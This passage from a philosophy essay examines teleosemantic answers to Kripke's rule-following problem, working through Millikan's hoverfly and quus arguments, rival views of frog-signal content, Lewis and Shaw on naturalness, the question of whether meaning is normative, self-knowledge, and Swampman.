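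Millikan accepts this result. She argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent food as food, because it can't see whether something is nutritious.

### What the detector responds to

On Neander's theory, a sensory signal means whatever the detector was selected for responding to. A frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value, because nutritional value has no effect on it, and selection can't have favoured an ability that no frog had. The frog's signal therefore means that there is something small, dark and moving. In the same way, the kimu's brain state means that there is something red. Neither meaning includes anything about poison, crows or snorf.

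A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is then making no mistake. Neander considers this an advantage of her theory, because the frog's visual system is doing exactly what it evolved to do and she finds it odd to call this an error. Her theory does allow for other mistakes. Frogs with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand, or even at their own legs, and their signals are false.

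The theory has more difficulty with events inside the eye. A frog responds to a dark object only by responding to the light that reaches its retina, so it is unclear why the signal is about the object and not the light. Neander adds a condition that makes the signal about the object, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Carolyn Price and Artiga have questioned whether this condition is consistent with the rest of the theory. Peter Schulte thinks it is consistent, but argues that it gives the wrong results in some cases, possibly including smell.

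Neander's theory covers only sensory signals. It could not explain thoughts about tomorrow, for example, because future events do not cause present thoughts. For the same reason, it could not replace Millikan's account of truth. A speaker who says that it is snowing in a city she can't see is not using a detector that responds to the snow.

### Flies as a kind of thing

Martínez proposes that a simple signal means a whole cluster of properties, and he thinks it is a mistake to pick one from the list of candidates. Flies are small, dark, mobile and nutritious, and these properties keep turning up together because flies produce more flies. Philosophers call a group of properties that some mechanism holds together in this way a homeostatic property cluster, and many of them think that biological species are clusters of this kind.

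The method has three steps. We first list the properties that help to explain why the detector evolved, such as being small, dark and nutritious. Next, we look for the mechanism that keeps these properties together. Finally, we add any other properties that the same mechanism keeps together with them. If more than one mechanism fits, we choose the most specialised. Without this rule, a signal about peaches might also be about the Earth's iron core if the whole Earth were one self-regulating system.

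For the frog, this gives "fly", which many people find the most natural answer. It also explains why snapping at a pellet is a mistake, since a pellet belongs to no such cluster.

Artiga objects that Martínez's method starts with every property that helps to explain the detector, including patterns of light on the retina. If those patterns have to be included, the resulting cluster may not be that of flies. Artiga also objects that some things animals represent, such as redness, are single properties rather than clusters, so Martínez would need a different theory for signals about them.

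Artiga therefore combines Martínez's idea with Millikan's. We start with what the user of the signal needed, which excludes the patterns of light. From the properties that remain, we choose the one that best explains why the others occur together. For example, dragonflies have nerve cells that respond to small moving targets and guide the hunt for prey. Suppose that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, winged and nutritious, but being small does not explain why it is nutritious. So the cells' signal means that there is a mosquito.

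The same method implies that honeybees that collect water to cool their hive represent what they collect as water, because being water explains why it is liquid and why it cools the hive when it evaporates. Biologists also describe the bees' behavior this way.

Dragonflies eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, and no single kind explains all the successes. Artiga accepts that the signal then means something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and considers this close enough to "bug". This seems a weak point, because the theory was supposed to avoid lists of alternatives. The theory also assumes an objective fact about which property best explains the others. Millikan could accept this assumption more easily than most, because she already needs objective facts about explanation to reject the quoverfly rule.

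### Leaving the question open

Bergman (2021) suggests in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that searching for a single answer is a mistake. The frog responds to dark specks in order to catch flies, and it catches flies in order to get food. The full explanation of its ancestors' success includes all three. Bergman proposes that there is no fact about which of them the frog's signal means.

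Bergman's main evidence is that philosophers disagree about what the right answer is, as well as about which theory gives it. The table shows what each of them would say about a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet.

| Philosopher | Meaning of the frog's signal | Is the signal false? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | There is frog food | Yes |
| Neander | There is something small, dark and moving | No |
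| Martínez | There is a fly | Yes |
| Artiga | There is a fly | Yes |
| Bergman | No single one of these | No settled answer |

Bergman argues that if there were a fact about what the signal means, we would expect more agreement about such a simple case. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, because people can disagree for a long time about questions that have answers.

Bergman also compares the frog's signal to a vague word. There may be no exact number of hairs a man must lose to be bald, but "bald" is still meaningful. The comparison shows that some indeterminacy is harmless. The two cases are not much alike, though, because a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of baldness, while a pellet is clearly a small, dark, moving thing and clearly not food.

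The proposal would be much harder to accept if it applied to people as well as frogs. Bergman argues that it need not apply to people, because they use their beliefs in inferences, and this makes the content of those beliefs more definite. Jones can think that her teacher approved an answer that was not the sum, and draw conclusions from that thought. The thought would be hard to make sense of if "the sum" meant whatever her teacher approves. The frog has no comparable way of distinguishing food from dark specks.

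This matters for Millikan's answer to Kripke, because "give the sum" and "give the answer the teacher would approve" are rivals like those in the frog's case. Both are ordinary rules that may help to explain why Jones learned to add as she did. Even if nothing settled which of them she follows, she would be right to answer 125 to 68 + 57, as long as her teacher could add. Neither rule would allow her to answer 5, so functional indeterminacy doesn't make quus a candidate again.

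The problem would remain for sums too long for any teacher to check. The rule about the teacher's approval gives no definite answer for these sums, but Kripke requires whatever makes "plus" mean addition to fix the answer in every case. Millikan could say that Jones has both purposes, winning approval and giving the sum, just as the hoverfly has both of his, and that winning approval is only a means of learning to give the sum. She would then have to show that human learning has this structure, and that "plus" gets its meaning from the end rather than the means.

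## Whether the argument depends on some properties being more natural than others

Jones should not answer 5 to 68 + 57, whether her purpose is to give the sum or to give the answer her teacher would approve. This conclusion depends on the idle-clause argument, which rejects quus and the quoverfly rule because each contains a clause that does nothing to explain past success. Yablo observes that Millikan's answer to Kripke rests on "strong claims" about what "really" explains success.

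Millikan herself makes the strongest of these claims, that the clause about 500° to 510° per second has to be *objectively* an addition to the hoverfly rule, and not merely an addition in the words people use. She bases this on the difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, which she says may be the same as the difference between laws of nature and regularities that merely happen to hold. For example, it is a law that unsupported stones fall, but even if every stone on a certain beach is grey, being on that beach doesn't make a stone grey. Millikan does not argue for either difference, because her project is to solve Kripke's problem, "not to defend common-sense ontology".

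### A language in which addition has the exception

In English, quus looks suspicious because its definition contains an exception. But we can invent a language in which addition is the function with the exception. Suppose that some people have no word for addition, and that two of their basic words are "quus" and "plive". Plive is this function:

x plive y = 5, if x and y are both less than 57

x plive y = x + y, otherwise

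| Numbers | plus | quus | plive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |

These people learn "quus" and "plive" from examples as children, just as we learn "plus", and neither word seems to them to involve an exception. To explain addition, they have to say:

x plus y = x quus y, if x and y are both less than 57

x plus y = x plive y, otherwise

To them, addition seems to switch from one function to another at 57. Even the function that always gives 5 seems complicated, since it is plive for small numbers and quus for the rest. We can object that quus and plive are the functions that really switch, but they can say the same about ours. (The example adapts one that Goodman gave for "grue".)

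The same construction works for the hoverfly. Let "quurn" mean "stay still if the image is moving clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second, and otherwise turn as the hoverfly rule requires". The quoverfly rule is then just "quurn". People who have this verb but no word for ordinary turning need an extra clause to state the hoverfly rule. They could use Millikan's test to argue that males caught females because they quurned, and that the extra clause explains nothing because it concerns a range no fly ever met. If the test consists only of deleting words, its result depends on the language we start from.

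Millikan has a partial answer, because Kripke asks what meaning consists in, not how we could know it. If there is a fact about which rule contains the extra clause, there can be a fact about the fly's purpose even if everyone is wrong about it. The invented language shows that we can't find out which rule contains the extra clause by comparing the lengths of definitions, but there may still be a fact about which one does.

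Kripke's sceptic grants us every fact about Jones except what Jones means, and so is in a weak position to deny that laws differ from coincidences. Denying this raises a much more general doubt, which affects physics as much as meaning. Still, Millikan's solution works only if the world contains similarities or laws that do not depend on how anyone describes the world.

### A rule with no instruction for the gap

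A different rival does not need an invented language. Millikan's words for what the quoverfly rule requires in the missing range are "at ease", which could mean that the fly must stay still or that it may do anything. If the fly may do anything, we get a third rule:

- If the image is moving at any velocity except clockwise between 500° and 510° per second, turn as the hoverfly rule requires.

We can call this the silent rule, because it has no instruction for the excepted range. The corresponding rule for Jones is to give the sum if both numbers are below 57. If she is following that rule, neither 5 nor 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57.

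| Rule | Outside the gap | Inside the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hoverfly rule | Turn | Turn |
| Quoverfly rule | Turn | Stay still |
| Silent rule | Turn | No requirement |

Millikan does not discuss the silent rule as a separate rival, so neither the following objection nor the reply to it is hers.

The objection is that the idle-clause argument now seems to count against the hoverfly rule. The silent rule takes longer to state, but it requires less of the fly. The hoverfly rule requires everything the silent rule does, and also requires a turn when the image is in the gap. If no female ever produced such an image, no ancestor succeeded by meeting that extra requirement. So if a purpose should include only what helped to explain past success, we should apparently leave that requirement out.

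A fly's ancestors met only finitely many exact velocities. Perhaps they succeeded at 412.36° and 412.38° per second but never met 412.37°. If their purpose did not cover anything untested, it would exclude nearly every new image, and flies would have almost no purposes. A defender of the silent rule therefore has to say that 412.37° is similar enough to the tested velocities to be covered, and then explain why 505° is not. This does not refute a sceptic who accepts that no purpose ever covers a new case, but someone who believes in purposes can't adopt the silent rule just because it is cautious.

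A better reply starts from why the past turns succeeded, and part of the explanation is geometrical. When females fly at their usual speed and distance, images moving at 500° to 510° per second come from females flying about 50° to 51° off a direct line to the male. The laws of motion are the same for these females as for those flying at 48° or 53°, and the same relation between the image and the turn leads to an interception.

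The other part is the mechanism. According to Millikan, the normal explanation of a fly's success refers to how its nervous system works and connects the retina to the muscles. If the nerves that produced the right turns at 499° and 511° per second worked in the same way both times, they would also produce the right turn at 505° per second. Similarly, a bridge that has carried 9-tonne and 11-tonne lorries did so because of its steel and shape, which would also support a 10-tonne lorry.

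On this reply, the requirement to turn at 505° per second follows from the general relation that explains why the turns in the tested cases succeeded, so we haven't added it ourselves. The reply also works for Jones's answer of 125, because she adds 68 and 57 by the same steps she uses for smaller numbers, and heaps of marbles combine in the same way whether they contain 50 or 60.

The reply is weaker when every fly has a blind spot. The nerves that explain success at 499° and 511° per second do not respond at 505°, so only the geometrical part of the explanation applies at that velocity. Millikan can say that the mechanism spread because it brought males to females, and that a female flying 50° off a direct line would be as good a mate as any other. A male that ignores her has therefore missed a female, but this relies on Millikan's distal rule, "If you see a female, catch it". Someone could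 object that a male with a blind spot doesn't see her and so has not broken the rule. So it is less certain that the fly makes a mistake in the blind-spot case than that it should turn at an untested velocity.

The reply also assumes that there are facts about when the same laws apply and when a mechanism works in the same way. David Lewis, who also proposed a solution to Kripke's problem, thought that laws depend on natural properties. He held that the laws are the generalisations in the system that best combines simplicity with informativeness. How simple a system is depends on the vocabulary used to state it, so he required the system to be stated in words for natural properties. Eddon and Meacham's *No Work for a Theory of Universals* develops alternatives to Lewis's accounts of laws and reference that do without natural properties. If such an account of laws succeeds, Millikan could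 rely on laws without ranking properties by how natural they are.

### Lewis's solution without a history

If objective similarity is enough to exclude quus, it is less clear why Millikan needs evolution. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), seven years before her paper, Lewis proposed a solution that relies on natural properties and does not mention selection.

Lewis begins by asking what gives a state of mind its content. One requirement is that the content fit what the state does. For instance, an intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. But many strange interpretations also fit. Suppose Jones takes good care of her health. We would say she wants a long life. But perhaps she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. If she knows she was born on a Tuesday, both desires lead to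 the same behaviour.

Lewis concludes that something besides fit must favour the ordinary interpretation, and he looks for it in what people think about rather than in the people themselves. He holds that some properties are more eligible to be the content of a thought because they are more natural. A property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of the most natural properties, such as having unit charge. This answers the people who say "plive", because the length of a definition is measured in only one vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains that philosophers who use this notion regard it as objective. If one property is more natural than another, it would be so even if there had never been any intelligent life.

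Lewis thinks that quadding is "worse by a disjunction" than adding, because its definition needs an "or" that the definition of adding does not, though he does not claim that adding is perfectly natural. On what he calls the naive solution, Jones intends addition because nothing in her constitutes an intention to do something different with large numbers. Lewis says that this solution requires us to accept natural properties.

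The sceptic might reply that Jones intended to go on in the same way only in some quus-like sense of "same". Lewis can answer that some properties are more natural than others, and that this limits what her intentions can be about, whether or not she intends to think about natural properties. Millikan's theory stops the regress in a similar way, because a rat does not have to interpret the inborn rule it follows.

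In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* (2015), Boghossian objects to using this solution for arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sees "no obvious notion of naturalness" that covers both natural properties and natural functions. Two electrons are alike because they have the same charge, and laws of physics mention charge. Addition is not a property of this kind. A person, an abacus and a calculator can all add, but it is hard to find a short physical description of what they have in common. We could instead compare functions by the lengths of their definitions in arithmetic, but this would be a different kind of naturalness, and the people who say "plive" could again ask why our arithmetical vocabulary is the right one.

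Millikan can avoid some of this difficulty. Her hoverfly example involves only physical things such as angles, velocities and nerves. For addition, she does not need to show that one function is more natural than another. If adding has been useful because of how heaps of marbles combine, that explanation already excludes quus.

But some numbers are larger than the number of particles in the universe, so there can be no heaps of that size. To extend the rule to these numbers, Millikan would need a mathematical reason for preferring addition, and Boghossian's objection would apply to her too. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) goes further and argues that physical properties alone can never make a thing objectively follow a mathematical rule. If so, this seems to count against Millikan as well as Lewis, since a history of learning adds only more physical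 facts.

Carla Merino-Rajme raised a different objection to Lewis in 2015. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that even if naturalness picks out the right function, it does not meet Kripke's normativity condition. Addition's being more natural than quaddition is a fact about the two functions, and it is not obvious how it could justify Jones in answering 125. If the condition requires only that Jones should say 125 if she wants to keep to her meaning, Lewis can reply that naturalness helps to fix that meaning, and that the correct answer follows from it. But if the condition also requires a reason that Jones could give for her answer, naturalness does not provide one.

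### Shaw's appeal to everyday regularity

In *Wittgenstein on Rules* (2023), James Shaw tries to keep Lewis's naive solution without the theory of natural properties. *Nordic Wittgenstein Review Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) presents his view with three commentaries and his replies.

Shaw starts with answers that Jones has given in good circumstances, from 1 + 1 = 2 up to 56 + 56 = 112. Alexander Miller's commentary compares two ways of continuing them:

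- 57 + 56 = 113, 57 + 57 = 114, and so on to 68 + 57 = 125
- 57 + 56 = 5, 57 + 57 = 5, and so on to 68 + 57 = 5

In Shaw's view, Jones means addition partly because the first continuation is more regular, in a sense of "regular" that a schoolchild could understand. He thinks this is an advantage over Lewis's theory, because people ignore the theory of natural properties when they decide what someone means.

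Hannah Ginsborg considers how the sceptic might reply that Jones may have meant to go on in the "quame" way, which is the same way for numbers below 57 and otherwise means saying 5. Ginsborg accepts that this reply misses the point if Kripke is asking only what constitutes meaning, because regularity can then help to determine what Jones means without Jones having to intend it. But Ginsborg thinks the sceptic also asks Jones to justify her confidence in 125, and that the appeal to regularity does not do this. Her objection therefore depends on whether Kripke's challenge includes a demand for justification. Commentators disagree about this. José Zalabardo, for example, thinks the demand is essential to the sceptic's argument, whereas Boghossian thinks it plays no role.

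Oskari Kuusela's objection applies even if the question is only about what constitutes meaning. Wittgenstein described a pupil who learns to add 2 but writes 1004, 1008 and 1012 after 1000, and insists he is going on in the same way. He would be right if the rule were "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 up to 2000". Kuusela concludes that what counts as the same depends on the rule, so sameness can't determine which rule someone is following.

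Shaw replies that the greater regularity of addition is more like an elementary fact of mathematics. A sceptic who lets us use our present words can't demand a special justification for it, any more than for 2 + 2 = 4. According to Olivia Sultanescu's review of *Wittgenstein on Rules* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shaw also says that there would be more and less regular ways of continuing the pattern of the tides even if no people existed. This is a reasonable answer to Kuusela, but it means that regularity does not depend on us. So Shaw, like Lewis, needs an objective difference between addition and quus, though Shaw describes it in everyday terms.

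Sultanescu also objects that Shaw assumes some of what needs to be explained. Shaw treats Jones's past uses of "plus" as part of a function and asks which function continues them best. This assumes that those uses were about numbers, but the sceptic wants to know how sounds and marks come to be about numbers at all. Millikan's hoverfly example avoids this problem because it begins with images, movements and offspring. To apply Millikan's account to Jones without this assumption, we would first have to describe how Jones's words and movements helped her deal with things like heaps of marbles, and then say what the words mean.

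Miller's own objection concerns self-knowledge. People usually know what they mean without working it out, yet what they mean seems to depend partly on what they go on to do. Shaw agrees that regularity does not explain how they can know this, and offers a separate explanation.

### What the history of success adds

Even if addition is the most regular way of continuing Jones's past answers, we still have to decide which of her answers to continue. In an example from Shaw, Jones learns that a brain injury has made her confuse "+" with "×", even in her memories, and that she used to multiply when she saw "+". She would probably conclude that she used to mean multiplication by "+". The answer to 68 + 57 that fits her earlier meaning would then be 3,876.

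Naturalness does not tell us which of a person's answers to extend to new cases. Smith, who never carries, answers 28 to 19 + 19. Addition without carrying treats every column the same way and has no exception like the one in quus, so naturalness gives us little reason to say that Smith means ordinary addition. Lewis could appeal to Smith's lessons, because he also thinks we should attribute thoughts that are reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life. But Smith's history would then do much to determine what he means, as it does in Millikan's account. Shaw could say that Smith's answers are not good uses of "plus", since he thinks people's approval and disapproval help identify the good ones. In that case, a teacher who approved of 28 might change what counts as correct.

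For Millikan, the relevant history consists of successes and the explanation for them. So if ordinary lessons gave Smith the purpose of adding, 28 is a mistake.

Restricting the record to successes also matters in the blind-spot case. Lewis would have to weigh how well the quoverfly rule fits the fly's behaviour against how unnatural the rule is, and he gives no exact method for doing so. Millikan does not need to weigh them, because staying still never led to mating and so is not among the successes she has to explain.

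| | What we have to continue or explain | What extends it to new cases | Why Smith's 28 could be a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | What a person does and would do | Natural properties | It would be reasonable to attribute addition to someone with Smith's upbringing |
| Shaw | Uses that people treat as good | Everyday regularity | People reject the answer |
| Millikan | Past successes | The laws and mechanism that explain them | Smith has the purpose of adding |

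The argument needs both the history of success and the assumption about laws or natural properties. It needs the assumption because, without an objective difference between the hoverfly and quoverfly rules, selection for following one would equally be selection for following the other. But the assumption alone does not explain how anything can go wrong. A law of nature covers falling stones even in places where no stone has ever fallen, but a stone that lands in the wrong place has not made a mistake.

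## Objections from obligation, self-knowledge and accidental duplicates

A heart, unlike a falling stone, can fail to do what it is for, but nobody thinks a heart that doesn't pump has neglected a duty. If Jones ought to answer 125 in a stronger sense than her heart ought to pump, Millikan has explained only the weaker sense.

### Correct answers and obligations

In her book *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007), the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that meaning involves no stronger "ought". She separates two claims about what follows if Jones means green by "green":

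- Correctness: Jones applies the word correctly to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
- Obligation: Jones ought to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

Hattiangadi accepts the first claim and rejects the second. In a 2010 review of *Oughts and Thoughts*, Hannah Ginsborg explains that "correctly" here only distinguishes Jones's uses that meet a standard from those that don't. It does not imply that Jones ought to meet the standard.

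Hattiangadi gives three arguments against the obligation. The first is that Jones can't apply "green" to every green thing, and nobody is obliged to do the impossible.

The second concerns a weaker obligation, to apply words only where they are true. Elugardo, in another review of *Oughts and Thoughts*, retells Hattiangadi's example of Matilda, who lies that her house is on fire. Matilda still means on fire by "on fire", and would not be lying if she didn't. Any wrong she has done is a moral one, not a misuse of the words.

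Hattiangadi's third argument is that the weaker obligation could not fix what a word means anyway. If Jones must apply "table" only to tables, it does not follow that the word is true of *all* tables.

Elugardo finds the third argument convincing but still defends an obligation. On his version, Jones ought to make sure that *if* she applies "green" to something, the thing is green. She can comply by saying nothing, so the obligation isn't impossible to meet. Ginsborg rejects principles of this kind, because the meaning of "green" gives Jones no reason to avoid false statements unless she already has a reason to speak the truth. Similarly, Papineau's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999) compares the "oughts" of thought with "you ought to tune your car well, if you want it to go fast".

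According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss also deny that meaning is normative in the stronger sense. Daniel Whiting defends the idea but allows that other considerations can override the obligations. On his view, Matilda is obliged not to say that her house is on fire, but she might have a good enough reason to say it anyway.

If Hattiangadi is right, Millikan needs only a standard that Jones's answers can fail to meet, and a purpose provides one. If Jones's purpose is to give the sum, he ought to say 125 in the same sense that a driver who wants to go fast ought to tune the car. Matilda is not a counterexample, because Millikan says only that *sincere* speakers have the purpose of speaking truly.

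Dropping the obligation also makes the task easier for Millikan's rivals. Ginsborg points out that Kripke's main objection to dispositional theories then loses its force. A dispositionalist can say that Jones is disposed to add, that tiredness sometimes interferes, and that her correct answers are the ones that express the disposition. Millikan's advantage then depends on cases like Smith's, who never carries even when nothing interferes.

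### Too many needs, and no one in authority

Hattiangadi removes one obstacle for Millikan's theory but still rejects it. She thinks that neither it nor any other existing theory can identify which uses of a word are mistakes. *Normatywność znaczenia jako odpowiednik doboru naturalnego* (Kaluziński 2014), a Polish study of teleosemantics, reports one of her reasons. People need vitamin C to avoid scurvy, to avoid an early death and to live long enough to have children. If biological needs determine what we represent, it seems arbitrary to choose one of these needs over the others.

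This is the same problem as in the frog case. It may leave some doubt about what a simple signal means, but it doesn't support the quus interpretation, since none of these needs gives Jones a reason to make an exception for large numbers.

Kaluziński adds an objection about a man who sincerely calls a cow a goat. He milks it and gets what he needs, so his statement seems to count as correct. If he calls it a cow but a neighbour has already milked it, his true statement seems to count as incorrect.

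This objection assumes that a statement is correct whenever making it satisfies a need. Millikan does not assume this, since her rat is supposed to avoid soap even if avoiding it does no good. On her view, correctness depends on how such statements helped in the past. It is harder to explain why the man's word "cow" doesn't mean "animal that gives milk", but that too is a form of the frog's problem.

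Martin Kusch makes the more basic objection that biological norms are norms only metaphorically, because nobody laid them down and nobody punishes a heart for breaking them. Pelland (2019), in *Grounding Normativity in Biology*, replies that Kusch assumes what he needs to prove. If every norm had to be introduced intentionally by someone, we would have to explain how that person's intentions came to have a definite content. Social convention can't be the source of all norms either, because conventions themselves must have started somehow.

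Pelland also tries to narrow the gap between a heart and someone who understands addition. The approximate number system is an inborn system that animals and infants use to estimate how many things are in front of them. Pelland argues that people build the intention to count, and then the intention to add, partly from what this system provides. Since natural selection shaped this system, Millikan's argument against the quoverfly rule should exclude quus-like reinterpretations of it.

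But the system becomes less precise as numbers grow. It could easily distinguish 125 things from 5, but hardly from 124. So it may help to exclude quus, but not a function that gives 124 for 68 + 57. To exclude that function, Pelland has to rely on how people learn exact counting, and he grants that psychologists have not settled the details.

Ginsborg thinks there is a kind of "ought" that is weaker than an obligation but stronger than mere sorting. When a pupil writes the even numbers up to 1000 and continues with 1002, we can see that this is appropriate before we have decided what rule the pupil is following. When someone points, it is appropriate to look from the wrist towards the fingertip, not the other way. Ginsborg suggests that "green" is meaningful to us partly because we take our own uses of the word to be appropriate in this way.

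A hoverfly presumably has no such attitude to its turns, so Millikan's account of the fly may leave out something important in people. But the attitude can't replace the standard, because someone who answered 5 might feel just as sure that it was the appropriate way to go on, and we would still need to explain why she was wrong.

### Being wrong and being out of step

Kripke's sceptical solution appeals to the community instead of to a fact about Jones. It describes when other people may *say* that she means addition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may say so if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for easy sums, and if her wrong answers aren't often bizarre. If she answers 115 to 68 + 57 because she forgot to carry, her mistake is understandable, but an answer of 5 would be bizarre. Saying what people mean in this way is useful because someone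 who wants to buy five apples needs a grocer who counts as they do.

But this practice also seems to follow a rule. Perhaps the community's rule is to say "Jones means addition" if her answers agree with theirs before next January or disagree with theirs after that. This rule and the ordinary one both fit everything people have said so far. If no fact determines which rule the community follows, we can't explain talk about meaning by appealing to the community's rule. Boghossian, Hattiangadi and Alexander Miller have argued along these lines that denying facts about meaning is incoherent.

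On George Wilson's reading of the sceptical solution, there are facts about what people mean, but speakers do not fix the standard in advance by pairing a word with a property. What they mean is settled only over time. Miller objects that the sceptic's challenge applies to this view too.

Millikan argues that agreement with other people is the wrong kind of standard for truth. She compares three things that can happen when someone plays with chess pieces, each of which has a parallel in language:

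| Chess | Jones answers 68 + 57 | Has she gone wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A player means to play chess with the others but has learned the wrong rules | She thinks "plus" is the English word for multiplication and says 3,876 | Yes, she doesn't know the language |
| A player is openly playing a different game | She and a friend use "plus" for multiplication in a private code, and she says 3,876 | No |
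| A player knows the rules of chess and loses | She means addition, forgets to carry and says 115 | Yes, her answer is false |

The first case is the only one in which knowing the language better would bring Jones into line with other speakers. In the third, she is like the clumsy jackstraws player. She already uses "plus" as everyone else does, but she needs to add more carefully.

The difference is clearest when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose the whole community forgets to carry in this one sum and answers 115. On Millikan's account they are all wrong, just as every hoverfly with the blind spot is wrong. Kripke's Wittgenstein offers no further fact about the community that would make 115 wrong, though he does not say that it would then be the right answer.

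The comparison with games does not by itself refute the sceptical solution. To say that a player has lost, we need a fact about which game she is playing, and the sceptic denies that there are such facts about meaning. But if Millikan's theory of purposes works, it explains how a whole community can agree on a false answer.

### How Jones knows that she means plus

On Millikan's account, what Jones means depends on lessons she may have forgotten and on ancestors she has never heard of. Yet she can know that she means plus without investigating this history.

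Jones may know what she means without studying her history, just as people could tell that water was boiling before they knew about molecules. But Millikan's theory should explain how she can know what she means.

Millikan replies that if Jones meant quus by "plus", the word would also mean quus in Jones's report "I mean plus", so the report would still be true. Millikan compares this to proposals by Donald Davidson and Tyler Burge in the late 1980s.

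| What Jones's history gives her | What "I mean plus" reports | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of adding | She means addition | Yes |
| The purpose of computing quus | She means quus | Yes |
| No purpose connected with "plus" | Nothing | No |

The first two rows show why Jones can't misreport her meaning in the way the objection suggests. But this reply achieves little. Jones's sentence is true in both rows, so its truth doesn't show that she knows which row she is in. Similarly, someone who wakes up in a strange town can truthfully say "I am here" without knowing where she is.

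The reply doesn't cover the case in the third row. Millikan allows that this case could arise if Jones's cognitive systems broke down completely. The reply also doesn't cover what Jones meant in the past. If "plus" changed its meaning for her overnight, her statement that she meant plus yesterday could be false.

Many readers think that Kripke's normativity condition, that meaning must justify Jones's answer, requires something stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kusch takes the condition to require a mental state that guides Jones and that she can cite in defence of her answer. José Zalabardo takes it to require conscious engagement with the facts that decide whether her answer is correct. A history of selection provides neither, so on either reading Millikan has ignored half of Kripke's question.

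Millikan does not try to meet such a demand. She says in a footnote that if the real paradox is that nothing in Jones's mind instructs her what to do, then neither Millikan nor Wittgenstein attempts a straight solution to it. This limit is reasonable, because the regress of interpretations counts against there being any such instruction.

Crispin Wright's version of the demand is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't require an instruction. He asks how people can be so reliable about what they mean, without effort or inference, when what they mean has to answer to what they do in situations they have never considered. For example, if Jones misreads a smudged "×" as "+", she can usually tell us at once that she was trying to add. Millikan could say that reporting one's purposes is a competence, which people have because accurate reports were useful. Her 1990 paper does not develop this account,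 so this part of the objection remains unanswered.

Millikan's footnote also mentions a puzzle that Margaret Gilbert raised with her. Meaning something seems complete at the moment a person means it, whether or not it is part of her consciousness. A history, unlike a disposition, can't exist at a moment. Millikan says she will not try to solve this puzzle either.

### Swampman

Davidson gave the best-known example of the puzzle in 1987. He imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. His body breaks up into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the change. Millikan had described a similar duplicate in her 1984 book, and *What Really Lives in the Swamp* (2025) traces the idea back to Boorse in 1976.

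Suppose that lightning makes a copy of Jones instead. The copy has never added anything and has no ancestors, but if we ask her for 68 + 57, she says 125. Critics of historical theories argue as follows:

1. Jones means addition by "plus".
2. Swamp-Jones is physically exactly like Jones and is in the same surroundings.
3. People who are alike in these ways mean the same things by their words.
4. So Swamp-Jones means addition by "plus".
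5. Swamp-Jones has no history.
6. So meaning addition does not require a history.

Davidson did not accept this argument. He thought that Swampman could not recognise his friends, because he had never met them, and could not mean anything by the sounds he made. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, agrees with his conclusion, but she is more concerned about Swampman's lack of an evolutionary past than about the lack of a personal past that concerned Davidson. On her view, none of Swampman's organs has a function, so thinking is no more the function of his brain than making good soup for cannibals would be.

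Both therefore reject the third premise. Physical likeness does not always determine what something is. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, because it came from the wrong source. But this comparison won't convince everyone, since it is much easier to believe that money depends on its origin than that thinking does.

Millikan argues that Swampman does not belong to the kind of thing that human psychology studies, to show that she is not merely choosing to use the word "thought" in an unusual way. A "real kind", in her sense, is a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so we can learn about the group by studying a few of them. We can learn about other frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copied genes and natural selection removes many harmful variations.

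You and Davidson belong to one real kind, the human species. Davidson and Swampman belong to another, because they have the same internal structure. It does not follow that you and Swampman share a real kind. If we know that humans salivate, we can infer that Davidson does, and therefore that his copy does. But according to Millikan, nothing directly connects the properties of humans in general with those of Swampman, so we can predict what he will do only from what we know about Davidson.

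This explains why psychologists might leave Swampman out of their science, but it may not answer someone who believes Swampman has thoughts. A critic can accept that Swampman isn't human but still say that thinking depends on how a brain is organised, whatever kind of creature it belongs to.

Millikan replies that Swampman's organisation would not determine what his thoughts were about. Swampman would greet Davidson's wife, so we might say that he is thinking of her. But if a convincing lookalike of one of Davidson's friends came to Berkeley from Australia, Swampman would greet her as that friend. He would also respond to a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland as if it were a rabbit. To exclude such encounters, we need a reason to count some possible situations and not others. If he can't see well without glasses, we also have to decide whether situations in which he wears them count.

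Millikan raised the same difficulty about Amos the mouse. She can appeal to the conditions in which Davidson learned to recognise people and things, but Swampman has never learned anything, so she has no such conditions to appeal to in his case.

Another response is to question whether an imaginary creature matters to Millikan's definition of functions, which is theoretical, like the chemist's definition of water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but was not H2O would not be water. David Papineau has made the same comparison in defence of teleosemantics. He adds that a history of selection is part of what makes representation the natural kind it is (Papineau 2022).

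The comparison shows that an imaginary case does not automatically refute a scientific theory. Still, Swamp-Jones makes the problem of self-knowledge worse. She would say "I mean plus" as confidently as Jones, but on Millikan's theory she would be in the third row of the table. Nothing in Jones's present experience shows that she isn't such a copy. She has excellent reasons to think she isn't, since such an accident is extremely unlikely, but then her confidence that she means anything at all depends partly on an assumption about her past.

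### Theories that drop the history

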